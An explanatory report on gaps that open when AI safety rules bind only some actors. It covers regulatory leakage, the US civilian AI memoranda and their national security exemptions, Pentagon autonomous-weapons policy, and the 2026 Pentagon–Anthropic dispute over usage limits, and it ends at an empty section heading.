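# Gaps Created When AI Safety Rules Bind Only Some Agencies or Actors

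## What happens when a rule covers only some actors

Rules on the safe use of artificial intelligence (AI) usually name who must follow them. A government may restrict its civilian agencies but exempt its intelligence agencies, or control what a company exports but overlook what the company's subsidiary buys abroad. The restricted work may then stop, or someone the rule does not cover may continue it. If the work continues, the rule has achieved less than compliance with it would suggest.

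In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala gives an old example from sea trade, in which merchants escaped a king's tax by landing their goods a short way down the coast, at a port where his law did not apply. If the king orders every port in his kingdom to collect the tax, those ports are *bound actors*, meaning agencies, companies or people that a given rule obliges. The port down the coast can unload the same ships without collecting the tax, so it is an *unbound actor*, one that can do the same activity but is not subject to the rule. The tax creates a *coverage gap*, which means that it restricts an activity for some actors but not for others. The gap exists as soon as the tax takes effect, even if no merchant ever switches ports.

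If ships change course because of the tax, that is *migration*, the movement of restricted activity from bound to unbound actors because of the rule. Ships that leave because the king's harbour has silted up do not count, even if they leave just as the tax begins. A merchant who picks the second port to escape the tax practises *regulatory arbitrage*, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under the weaker of two sets of rules. Migration can also happen without such planning. If the tax leads the king's merchants to raise their prices and their customers buy from foreigners instead, trade moves even though no merchant has rerouted a ship.

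### Three routes out of a rule

The most direct way for an office to get around a rule is to pass the task to an exempt agency or ask that agency for the result, much as police officers in cities that ban facial recognition have asked neighbouring forces to run searches. In the United States, exempt agencies usually belong to the *intelligence community* (the agencies and offices that federal law lists as intelligence elements, including the CIA and the NSA) or operate *national security systems*, which are government information systems used for intelligence, cryptologic, command or weapons functions. Lawmakers who want to keep an exemption without lowering the standard can add an *equivalence clause*, which requires the exempt body to meet standards at least as strict as those it is exempt from.

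An agency can also avoid a rule by using a contractor or other private body. A rule on what an agency may do with AI does not automatically govern the companies that sell to it, so a company can run the system and sell the agency the output, such as a list of matches or a score. Even where the rule does cover the contractor, the contractor may hand the work to a subcontractor with no duty of its own. The standard legal answer is a *flow-down clause*, a contract term that obliges a contractor to impose the same duty on its subcontractors, but it works only as far down the chain as someone checks compliance.

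The third is a *foreign affiliate*, a company abroad that a domestic company owns or controls, or that has the same owners. The parent obeys the law at home while the affiliate buys the hardware or does the work in a country without the rule. Affiliates share money, staff and know-how with the bound company, so the move can be cheap. But the home government can regulate the parent to influence the affiliate, which it can't do with an unrelated foreign rival. *Consolidated supervision*, in which one lead regulator oversees a whole corporate group, including its foreign affiliates, relies on this link.

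### Why gaps open and stay open

Governments often fail to block these routes even when they notice them. The legal scholar William Buzbee explains this with the idea of a "regulatory commons", by analogy with the shared pasture that herders ruin because none of them owns it. Several authorities could act on a problem, but none is clearly in charge of it. The public is unlikely to blame any one regulator for a problem it shares with others, and the other regulators, which it cannot control, may make its own rule ineffective. Acting therefore earns little political credit for the effort, and each regulator's safest choice is to leave things as they are. Buzbee contrasts this with theories, many of them from public choice (the economic study of political self-interest), that predict too much regulation. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (Foster and Swiney, 2021) applies the idea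 to three Hawai‘i counties that passed their own ordinances on biotechnology, a field where federal, state and local powers overlap and fit the problem badly.

Jacob Gersen's 2006 article *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* begins with the statutes that give agencies authority. Jurisdiction overlaps when two agencies have power over the same matter, and underlaps when no agency has power over part of a matter. In a coverage gap, which resembles underlap, the power to restrict an activity exists but does not reach some of the actors who carry it out. Overlap also takes several forms. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen 2014) discusses shared jurisdiction under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, and its headings include "either-or enforcement" and "Mother-May-I", a name for needing another's permission.

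Authority in American government is normally divided. According to figures in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, the average US law delegates power to almost three executive agencies and contains about two and a half clauses that give more than one actor authority over the same regulatory activity. Many such laws do not require the agencies to coordinate, and most joint policymaking by agencies is voluntary.

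Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi wrote the standard account of what can be done about this. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue against merging agencies as the general cure, because consolidation can create as many problems as it solves, and set out ways to make separate agencies work together:

- Consultation duties, which run from weak to strong. An agency may be free to consult another, or have to. A stronger version makes it respond publicly to what it hears, or treat the other agency's view as the default. The strongest requires the other agency's concurrence, which amounts to a veto.
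- Interagency agreements, typically memoranda of understanding in which agencies settle who does what.
- Joint policymaking, above all joint rules. After the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, the Environmental Protection Agency's power over vehicle emissions potentially overlapped with the highway safety agency's power over fuel economy, and the two agencies wrote a joint rule.
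- Presidential direction, through White House policy offices and councils and through central review of regulations.

Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing whether agencies' powers overlap with whether the agencies coordinate. The warning applies to coverage gaps, since an exempt agency that must consult can still ignore the advice it receives. A concurrence requirement would prevent that, but somebody with authority over the exempt agency has to impose it. Presidential direction looks the most promising for exempt agencies, since Freeman and Rossi find the President well placed to impose coordination on the executive branch, and to some extent even on independent agencies. None of the four tools reaches a contractor or a foreign affiliate unless an agency already has power over that company.

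### Useful overlap and deliberate exemptions

Dividing authority untidily between agencies can have benefits. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore drilling rig. If the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management fails to enforce safety standards rigorously, a Coast Guard inspection may still find that the rig falls short of international standards. Overlap can also make agencies compete, a benefit for which Freeman and Rossi cite Gersen, and it makes capture harder because an interest group has to win over several regulators instead of one. But divided authority also has drawbacks. Weaver (2014) quotes a press account that described the Volcker rule, a limit on banks' trading for their own profit, as "unfinished and unenforced" while five agencies worked on the fine print. Biber (2012), responding to Freeman and Rossi, thinks there will always be a choice between lumping decisions together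 and splitting them up.

This defence of overlap does not apply to gaps. The rig is safer because two inspectors cover it, whereas a gap leaves some actors with none. Justifying a gap requires a reason for leaving out that particular actor. Congress may divide authority on purpose to keep an agency independent, to use specialist knowledge, or to strike a bargain that no single agency would honour. Freeman and Rossi cite Richard Posner's case against centralising US intelligence after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which rested on the value of diversity and competition among the agencies. An intelligence agency might also argue that a public inventory of its AI systems would inform its adversaries. That argument supports exempting the agency from publishing the inventory, but it is a much weaker reason for exempting it from testing the systems.

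Other gaps are accidents. Legislatures add powers piece by piece over decades, and the result can be, as Freeman and Rossi put it, "something no one would vote for again". They expect even accidental arrangements to persist, because committees guard their oversight powers and agencies guard their budgets. But an exemption that somebody fought for will be harder to remove than a drafting mistake. Members of Congress may support coordination that fixes an accident, but will probably resist it where the fragmentation serves their constituents or lets them take credit and spread blame.

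### How much of the benefit leaks away

Environmental economists have studied coverage gaps as "incomplete regulation", meaning rules that apply to only some of the facilities that cause a pollution problem. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) models such rules in an industry with imperfect competition, where firms are few or large enough to influence the price, and uses the model to simulate a carbon dioxide scheme for California's electricity sector.

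A carbon price raises costs at the power plants it covers, so they produce less. Buyers can get the same electricity from uncovered plants, which then produce more and emit more. Economists call this rise in emissions *leakage*, and its size depends on how easily unregulated production can replace regulated production. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, leakage under regional climate policies can offset a substantial part of the reduction among regulated producers, or even reverse it. Even a small shift in production can cause a reversal if the uncovered plants are dirty enough.

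The same reasoning applies to any partial rule. Let R be the fall in the activity among bound actors. Let L be the *leakage rate*, the rise in activity among unbound actors caused by the rule, divided by the fall among bound actors. Let h be the harm done by one unbound act relative to one bound act. The rule prevents R acts and sets off LR new ones, each h times as harmful, so

net benefit = R(1 − Lh)

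in units of the harm that one bound act would have done. Suppose a rule ends 100 uses of some AI tool among bound agencies and L is 0.4. Forty uses reappear elsewhere. If they are exactly as harmful as the old ones (h = 1), the net benefit is 60. If each does two and a half times the harm (h = 2.5), the forty new uses do as much damage as the hundred that stopped, and the benefit is zero. Any higher h makes the rule counterproductive.

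A leakage rate of 0.4 is plausible. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative estimates of 25–30%, or much higher, for steel under the European Union's emissions trading scheme if environmental efficiency does not improve.

The break-even point is h = 1/L. With a leakage rate of 0.1, the unbound acts would have to be ten times as harmful to cancel the gain, and with complete leakage, any extra harm makes matters worse. For AI, h is probably harder to estimate than L. A contractor that keeps no logs and faces no inspections may well have an h above 1. An exempt agency with strict internal rules may have an h below 1. At h = 0.5, the same 40% leakage leaves a benefit of 80. An equivalence clause lowers h without changing L.

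L can also fall below zero. If unbound actors copy the rule, harmful activity drops among them too and the benefit exceeds R. (The formula says nothing about what the rule costs or what good the restricted activity did, so a positive result does not by itself make a rule worth having.)

### Whether AI developers flee regulation

The size of L for AI is disputed. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. A company may also leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would cost them more, or when they fear that defiance will bring stricter rules.

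The model has four possible outcomes among countries. States may keep separate regimes and accept some arbitrage, or they may harmonise their rules. One strict jurisdiction may set the standard for everybody (the "Brussels effect"), as when Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate, which is a negative leakage rate in the terms above. Or the market may split along national lines. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the journal article that presents the argument in full, describes a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation. It predicts strategic fragmentation, with states cooperating only where they benefit. It interprets the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States.

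Their examples show that companies can respond to a rule in ways other than moving. Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Such withdrawal reduces the activity in Europe and causes leakage only if someone else takes it up. Lancieri and his co-authors also contend that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law. In that case, the rule formally binds every company, but the regulator responsible for enforcing it is the weak point.

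*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that warnings that regulation will push AI development elsewhere are overstated. Some of these warnings come from AI companies, including OpenAI, which told the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with minimal oversight. Abiri argues that good regulation often costs little and sometimes speeds things up. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Median review times for new US drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri also draws on Anu Bradford's argument that Europe lags in technology mainly because of its capital markets, bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and labour law. Countries that companies might move to may also have their own rules. China has had binding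 rules on generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months.

Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. A larger limitation here is that his evidence comes mostly from finance, the environment and medicines, and concerns whether regulation slows innovation, not whether AI developers moved. The evidence that rules drive developers away is no better. In a survey that Abiri cites, 43% of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, but this does not show that any did, and the submission reporting the survey also pointed to shortages of talent and growth capital. Anthropic warned in a 2025 submission that US developers might have to relocate, but because of unmet energy needs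 rather than safety rules. Marwala warns that developers "might move" but gives no case of one that did. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, asserts without data that risk migrates from regulated to unregulated domains.

So Abiri is right that nobody has shown a general flight from AI regulation, but part of his own argument makes coverage gaps look more serious. He argues that no country can keep a lead for long, and reports that the best US model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He adds that about two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* without the developer's permission. If abilities spread this fast and a rule binds only the makers of *frontier models* (those among the most capable at the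 time), a growing number of actors outside the rule will be able to do the same things, even if no company relocates.

### Three grades of evidence

People arguing about partial rules tend to start from the claim that someone could do a restricted activity elsewhere and end up assuming that someone does. Distinguishing the two claims requires a scale with three grades.

*Documented migration* is the highest level. It requires a record that links a particular restricted activity to an unbound actor and shows that the rule was the reason. The record may be an email, an audit, a court finding, an official inquiry, or a statistical study that compares what happened with what would have happened without the rule. In the example of the king's tax, a merchant's letter telling his captain to use the other port because of the tax would qualify.

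*Inferred migration* means that activity rose among unbound actors, or bound actors gave it up, at a time and place that fit the rule, but another cause could explain the change. For example, harbour books may show more landings down the coast in the year of the tax, but a good harvest inland could also have increased them.

The lowest grade is a *coverage gap with no known migration*. The rule does not bind an actor capable of doing what it restricts, but no public evidence shows that anyone has used this gap. An observer can tell only that the restricted activity could move from a covered actor to an uncovered one.

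The grades measure proof and indicate little about scale. One documented case shows that L is above zero, but not how large it is. Measuring L requires counting the activity of both covered and uncovered actors, as economists have done for bank loans and carbon emissions. The lowest grade also means different things for different actors. A city police force has to answer public records requests, so if nobody finds misuse after years of looking, that is some evidence against it. An intelligence agency classifies its records and a private affiliate abroad need not publish any, so a lack of findings there is compatible with no use of the gap or with a great deal.

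## US federal AI rules and the national security exemption

The US government has one set of AI rules for its ordinary work and another for intelligence and military systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued the current civilian rules in two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. Neither applies to AI inside a national security system. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from M-25-21's main safeguards and from all of M-25-22.

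M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much stayed the same. But agencies no longer have to assess a system's effect on equity and fairness, mitigate algorithmic discrimination, notify people negatively affected by the AI, or let people opt out (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*).

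### What a civilian agency has to do

An agency starts by deciding whether a use of AI is *high-impact*. M-25-21 applies this label when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several things. They include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. A use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. (M-25-22 repeats the definition with the words "the primary basis", which is narrower, since a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one.)

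OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use does not meet the definition. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants, or quality checks before a job offer, probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

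If a use is high-impact, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment. An agency that cannot see the code or the model can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
- Write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its data, its costs and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
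- Monitor the system after deployment for poor performance and harmful effects.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify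 it every year.

An agency therefore grants its own waivers, and the main check on it is public disclosure. It must publish a summary of each waiver, and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, to the extent that law and government policy allow. It must also inventory its AI uses at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a separate entry for every high-impact use.

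M-25-22 applies these duties to purchasing. Before buying a system, an agency must identify its foreseeable uses and judge, as far as practicable, whether any is likely to be high-impact. It must also test the systems on offer to the greatest extent practicable. The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices and let the agency monitor the system regularly. Vendors must allow time and access for independent evaluation, and the agency should not give them access to its evaluation data. M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. It does not require a flow-down clause, so a vendor's duties need not extend to its subcontractors.

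### What the memoranda leave out

The exclusion for national security systems depends on the system, whichever agency owns it. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines such a system as an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on the agency's behalf, and that meets at least one of these conditions:

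- Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic activities related to national security.
- It involves the command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, do not qualify under this condition.
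- Procedures for protecting classified information apply to it at all times.

An agency cannot exempt its work from the civilian rules just by calling it sensitive. But the definition of a national security system is broad, and its final condition depends on how the agency handles information, regardless of what the system does. A civilian department with a permanently classified database therefore has a national security system, even if the department has no military or intelligence role.

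The exclusion for intelligence agencies depends instead on who is using the AI. M-25-21 exempts these agencies from deciding which uses are high-impact, from the minimum practices and from the inventory. If the CIA used an AI tool to rank applicants for clerical jobs on an unclassified computer that met none of the six conditions, the minimum practices still would not apply. The statutory list of intelligence elements also includes offices inside the FBI, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, so the rules can bind some offices in a department but not others.

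The Defense Department has a much smaller exemption. The department does not have to produce an inventory, but it must follow M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact AI outside national security systems. For example, an AI tool that diagnoses patients in a military hospital would need testing and an impact assessment, but it would not have to be listed in a public inventory.

### The national security track

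On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a separate instruction for national security systems. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies to act with "responsible speed" while protecting civil liberties, privacy and safety. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that NSM-25's requirements applied to the intelligence community and to nearly every other agency that used AI as part of a national security system.

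The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from the steps critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. It classed others as high-impact, including real-time identification of people from biometrics alone for military or police action. High-impact uses were allowed, but agencies had to catalogue them and follow minimum practices much like the civilian ones.

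The framework also provided that either it or OMB memorandum M-24-10 and its successors would govern all federal use of AI, but this did not guarantee that the governing document contained any safeguards. The framework covered AI in national security systems, so the CIA's tool for ranking clerical applicants seems to have come under the OMB memorandum instead, but OMB's minimum practices did not apply to the CIA.

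NSM-25 outlasted the Biden civilian memoranda by more than a year. In April 2025, Lee and colleagues predicted that the Trump administration would revoke or heavily revise it, and President Trump revoked it on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

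NSPM-11 does contain safeguards, but in general terms. AI for national security must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. In place of the framework's list of banned uses, the public text tells agencies not to build ideological bias into AI, and not to use it for censorship or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already unlawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy advocacy group, complains that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights. (NSPM-11 also orders agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.)

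Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave the OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a more detailed policy for governing AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. Another presidential policy re-established the committee, an interagency body, that same month (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The AI policy "should maximize consistency" with civilian requirements such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". This resembles an equivalence clause but is much weaker, because it allows any departure from the civilian rules that the drafters consider appropriate. OMB's role may help, because OMB wrote the civilian rules and would have to agree to any weaker ones.

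The policy was due by 3 September 2026. There is no known public text of it or report of its release, but it may exist. NSPM-11 does not require publication, so the committee and OMB could have sent the policy only to the agencies. Section 3(d) requires a classified annex by the same date, which could also exist without any public sign.

If the government has not issued the policy, national security AI has had no detailed government-wide rules since June 2026. Agencies may still have internal policies from the NSM-25 period, because NSPM-11 requires them to align their policies with the new guidance after it comes out. In the formula for a partial rule's net benefit, this matters mainly for h, the harm of an unbound use relative to a bound one. NSM-25's framework probably kept h down, even though the OMB memoranda did not apply. Its repeal could raise h even if every AI system stays with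 its current user.

### Weapons rules have a different border

The Pentagon has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it.

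Directive 3000.09 is an internal Defense Department order, so it binds only that department. The CIA, which has used armed drones for more than two decades, is outside the department and is therefore a fully unbound actor. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so the directive binds them even though the OMB memoranda's main safeguards do not. An autonomous CIA weapon would fall into a coverage gap, but no public record shows that the CIA has fielded one that the directive would have restricted, or that the Pentagon has passed such a project to the CIA.

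NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the same early-September deadline. There is no reliable public report that the Pentagon issued the update. Part of the difficulty may be the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which Tan (2026) describes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A narrower definition would open a gap inside the department, because a weapon outside the definition would not need the directive's special approval.

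Congress may put some of these limits into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. By July, a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules create no legal duty until both chambers pass the 2027 defence bill and the President signs it, and committee text often changes before then.

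Even if the Senate text became law unchanged, it would govern the Defense Department but not the CIA. It would be more durable than the directive because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but cannot repeal a statute.

The Pentagon's compliance is also hard to check. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive. A legislative provision summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice could have a classified annex. This would help Congress oversee the department, but it would not cover the CIA.

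### One face-matching tool in three settings

The duties that come with a commercial facial recognition tool depend on where it runs and who chose to use it.

A civilian benefits office buys the tool so applicants can log in by taking a photo of themselves. M-25-21 presumes this use is high-impact because it explicitly lists biometric control of access to benefit services. The office must test the tool, assess its effects and give wrongly rejected applicants a way to reach a human. M-25-22 also covers the purchase, so the contract must let the office keep testing the tool once it is in use.

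If a government agency runs the same tool in a permanently classified system to compare travellers' faces with intelligence files, neither OMB memorandum applies, even though a mistake could be worse than a failed login. Until June 2026, NSM-25's framework would have treated some such uses as high-impact, for example real-time identification for police action. The remaining public rules are NSPM-11's general requirement for testing and accountability, the Constitution, and other existing law. The section 3(c) policy, if it exists, may add more.

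In the third setting, a benefits agency hires a firm to look for duplicate claims, under a contract that does not mention AI. To save time, the firm's staff run claimants' photographs through the tool and send the agency a list of suspected duplicates. M-25-22 does not govern this use because the AI is "used incidentally by a contractor", meaning the contractor chooses to use it and the contract does not require it. OMB evidently saw the risk, since M-25-22 tells agencies to consider whether a solicitation should require vendors to disclose their use of AI, but it leaves the decision to each agency.

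M-25-21 has no exclusion for incidental use, and it covers AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency. If officials stop someone's benefits mainly because their name is on the firm's list, the minimum practices arguably apply to the agency, because the memo presumes that detecting benefit fraud is a high-impact use. But the agency cannot test a tool it does not know about, so a disclosure clause would help claimants more here than another testing requirement. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, would introduce AI-specific contract rules on 19 October 2026, so contracts may now contain additional terms.

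| Duty | Civilian benefits office | National security system | Contractor's incidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required by M-25-21 | Required in general terms by NSPM-11 | Arguably the agency's duty under M-25-21, if it relies on the result |
| Impact assessment with independent review | Required | No public requirement | Same as for testing |
| Human review and appeal | Required when appropriate | No AI-specific public requirement | Same as for testing |
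| Public inventory entry | Required | Not required | Unlikely if the agency does not know of the tool |
| M-25-22 contract terms | Required in new and renewed contracts | Not required | Not required; disclosure clause optional |
| Public summary of waivers | Required | Not required | Only if the agency treats the use as its own |

### Whether work has moved

These three settings show that an agency could reduce its duties by moving a tool into a national security system or by letting a contractor choose the method. Both are gaps in coverage, but no public evidence shows that an agency has used either one because of the OMB memoranda.

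Researchers cannot calculate a leakage rate from the AI inventories, because the inventories cover only one side of the boundary. Intelligence agencies and the Defense Department publish no such inventory, and civilian agencies need not list AI in their national security systems. A researcher could perhaps count the tools that leave the public lists, but not those that enter exempt systems. If a face-matching tool appears in an agency's 2024 inventory and is missing two years later, the agency may have stopped using it, merged it with another entry or moved it into a classified system.

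If many high-impact tools had disappeared from the lists just before 3 April 2026, when the minimum practices became due, that would be a reason to suspect avoidance. But the migration would be inferred at best, because an agency might have retired a poor tool to avoid the cost of testing it. Comparisons with earlier years are even harder because M-24-10 divided risky uses into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, while M-25-21 has a single high-impact category.

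Migration into national security systems will probably be limited. Most civilian work does not meet the statutory definition, and classifying a benefits system would make it nearly useless to the people who apply through it. Departments with both police and intelligence offices have more opportunity, because their staff may already share data and buildings. A contractor's incidental use is easier still, since it can happen without anyone planning to evade a rule.

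An agency may also find it simpler to keep a tool and decide that it is not high-impact. The personnel office's advice on hiring shows how much can depend on that decision. Like migration, this takes the tool outside the safeguards, but no activity moves to an unbound actor. If the use is on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, the agency has to publish a summary of its reasoning, so this kind of avoidance should at least leave a public record.

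### The case for the exemption and Deeks's reply

Supporters of separate rules can cite secrecy, but secrecy is a better reason to withhold an inventory than to skip testing. M-25-21 already exempts the Defense Department from producing an inventory while still requiring it to test high-impact AI that is not part of a national security system.

The administration puts more weight on speed. The White House blamed "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations for slow adoption of AI, while competitors developed military AI with little regard for oversight. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 refers to "surging demand" for AI. Delays can kill people in a war, and an impact assessment designed for a benefits office may not suit a system that intercepts missiles. These are reasons for different procedures or a quick emergency waiver, but they are less persuasive for an intelligence agency's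 recruitment software, which M-25-21 exempts just as fully.

Another argument is that other overseers already watch these agencies. Inspectors general can investigate them from inside and read classified records. The intelligence committees in Congress can question officials in closed session and cut programmes' funding. If these overseers do their job well, an exempt agency might be more careful than a civilian agency that files compliance forms nobody reviews.

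Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, challenges this reliance on existing overseers in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first black box is national security work, which is hidden from the public by secrecy. The second is AI, because even people with full security clearance often cannot tell how a system arrived at its output. The public depends on cleared overseers to examine the secret work. Deeks argues that AI makes their job harder, since they may lack the expertise to judge a system and the officials who use it may not understand it well enough to explain it.

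Her argument shows why overseers need more than access to classified files. An inspector general who receives a list of face matches also needs to know the tool's error rate, which someone must have tested the tool to find. The minimum practices would produce that information, so exempting an agency from them also weakens the overseers who are supposed to make up for the exemption. Her argument does not show that the existing overseers have failed in a particular case, and secrecy would make such a failure difficult to document.

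Deeks suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI roughly as it regulates covert action. Under the covert action statute, the President must approve an operation in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees, usually before it starts. A similar law for AI could cover both the CIA and the Pentagon without making their systems public. It could also allow urgent action, as the covert action statute does by giving the President up to 48 hours to put a finding in writing when there is no time to do so first.

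## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

An AI supplier can prohibit by contract uses that the law does not. Anthropic's terms with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits bound only the agencies and contractors that used Claude. An office that wanted to do either could buy another company's model instead of going through an exempt agency or a foreign affiliate.

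Anthropic also had no way to enforce the limits except through the contract. In one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, federal judge Rita Lin found that the company could not see how the department used the model (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security users, scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

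### From negotiation to a ban

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage limit and allow the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most limits but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

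Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, though he wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the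 department on improving the models. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies. State Department staff received internal instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes.

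### Why the surveillance limit mattered

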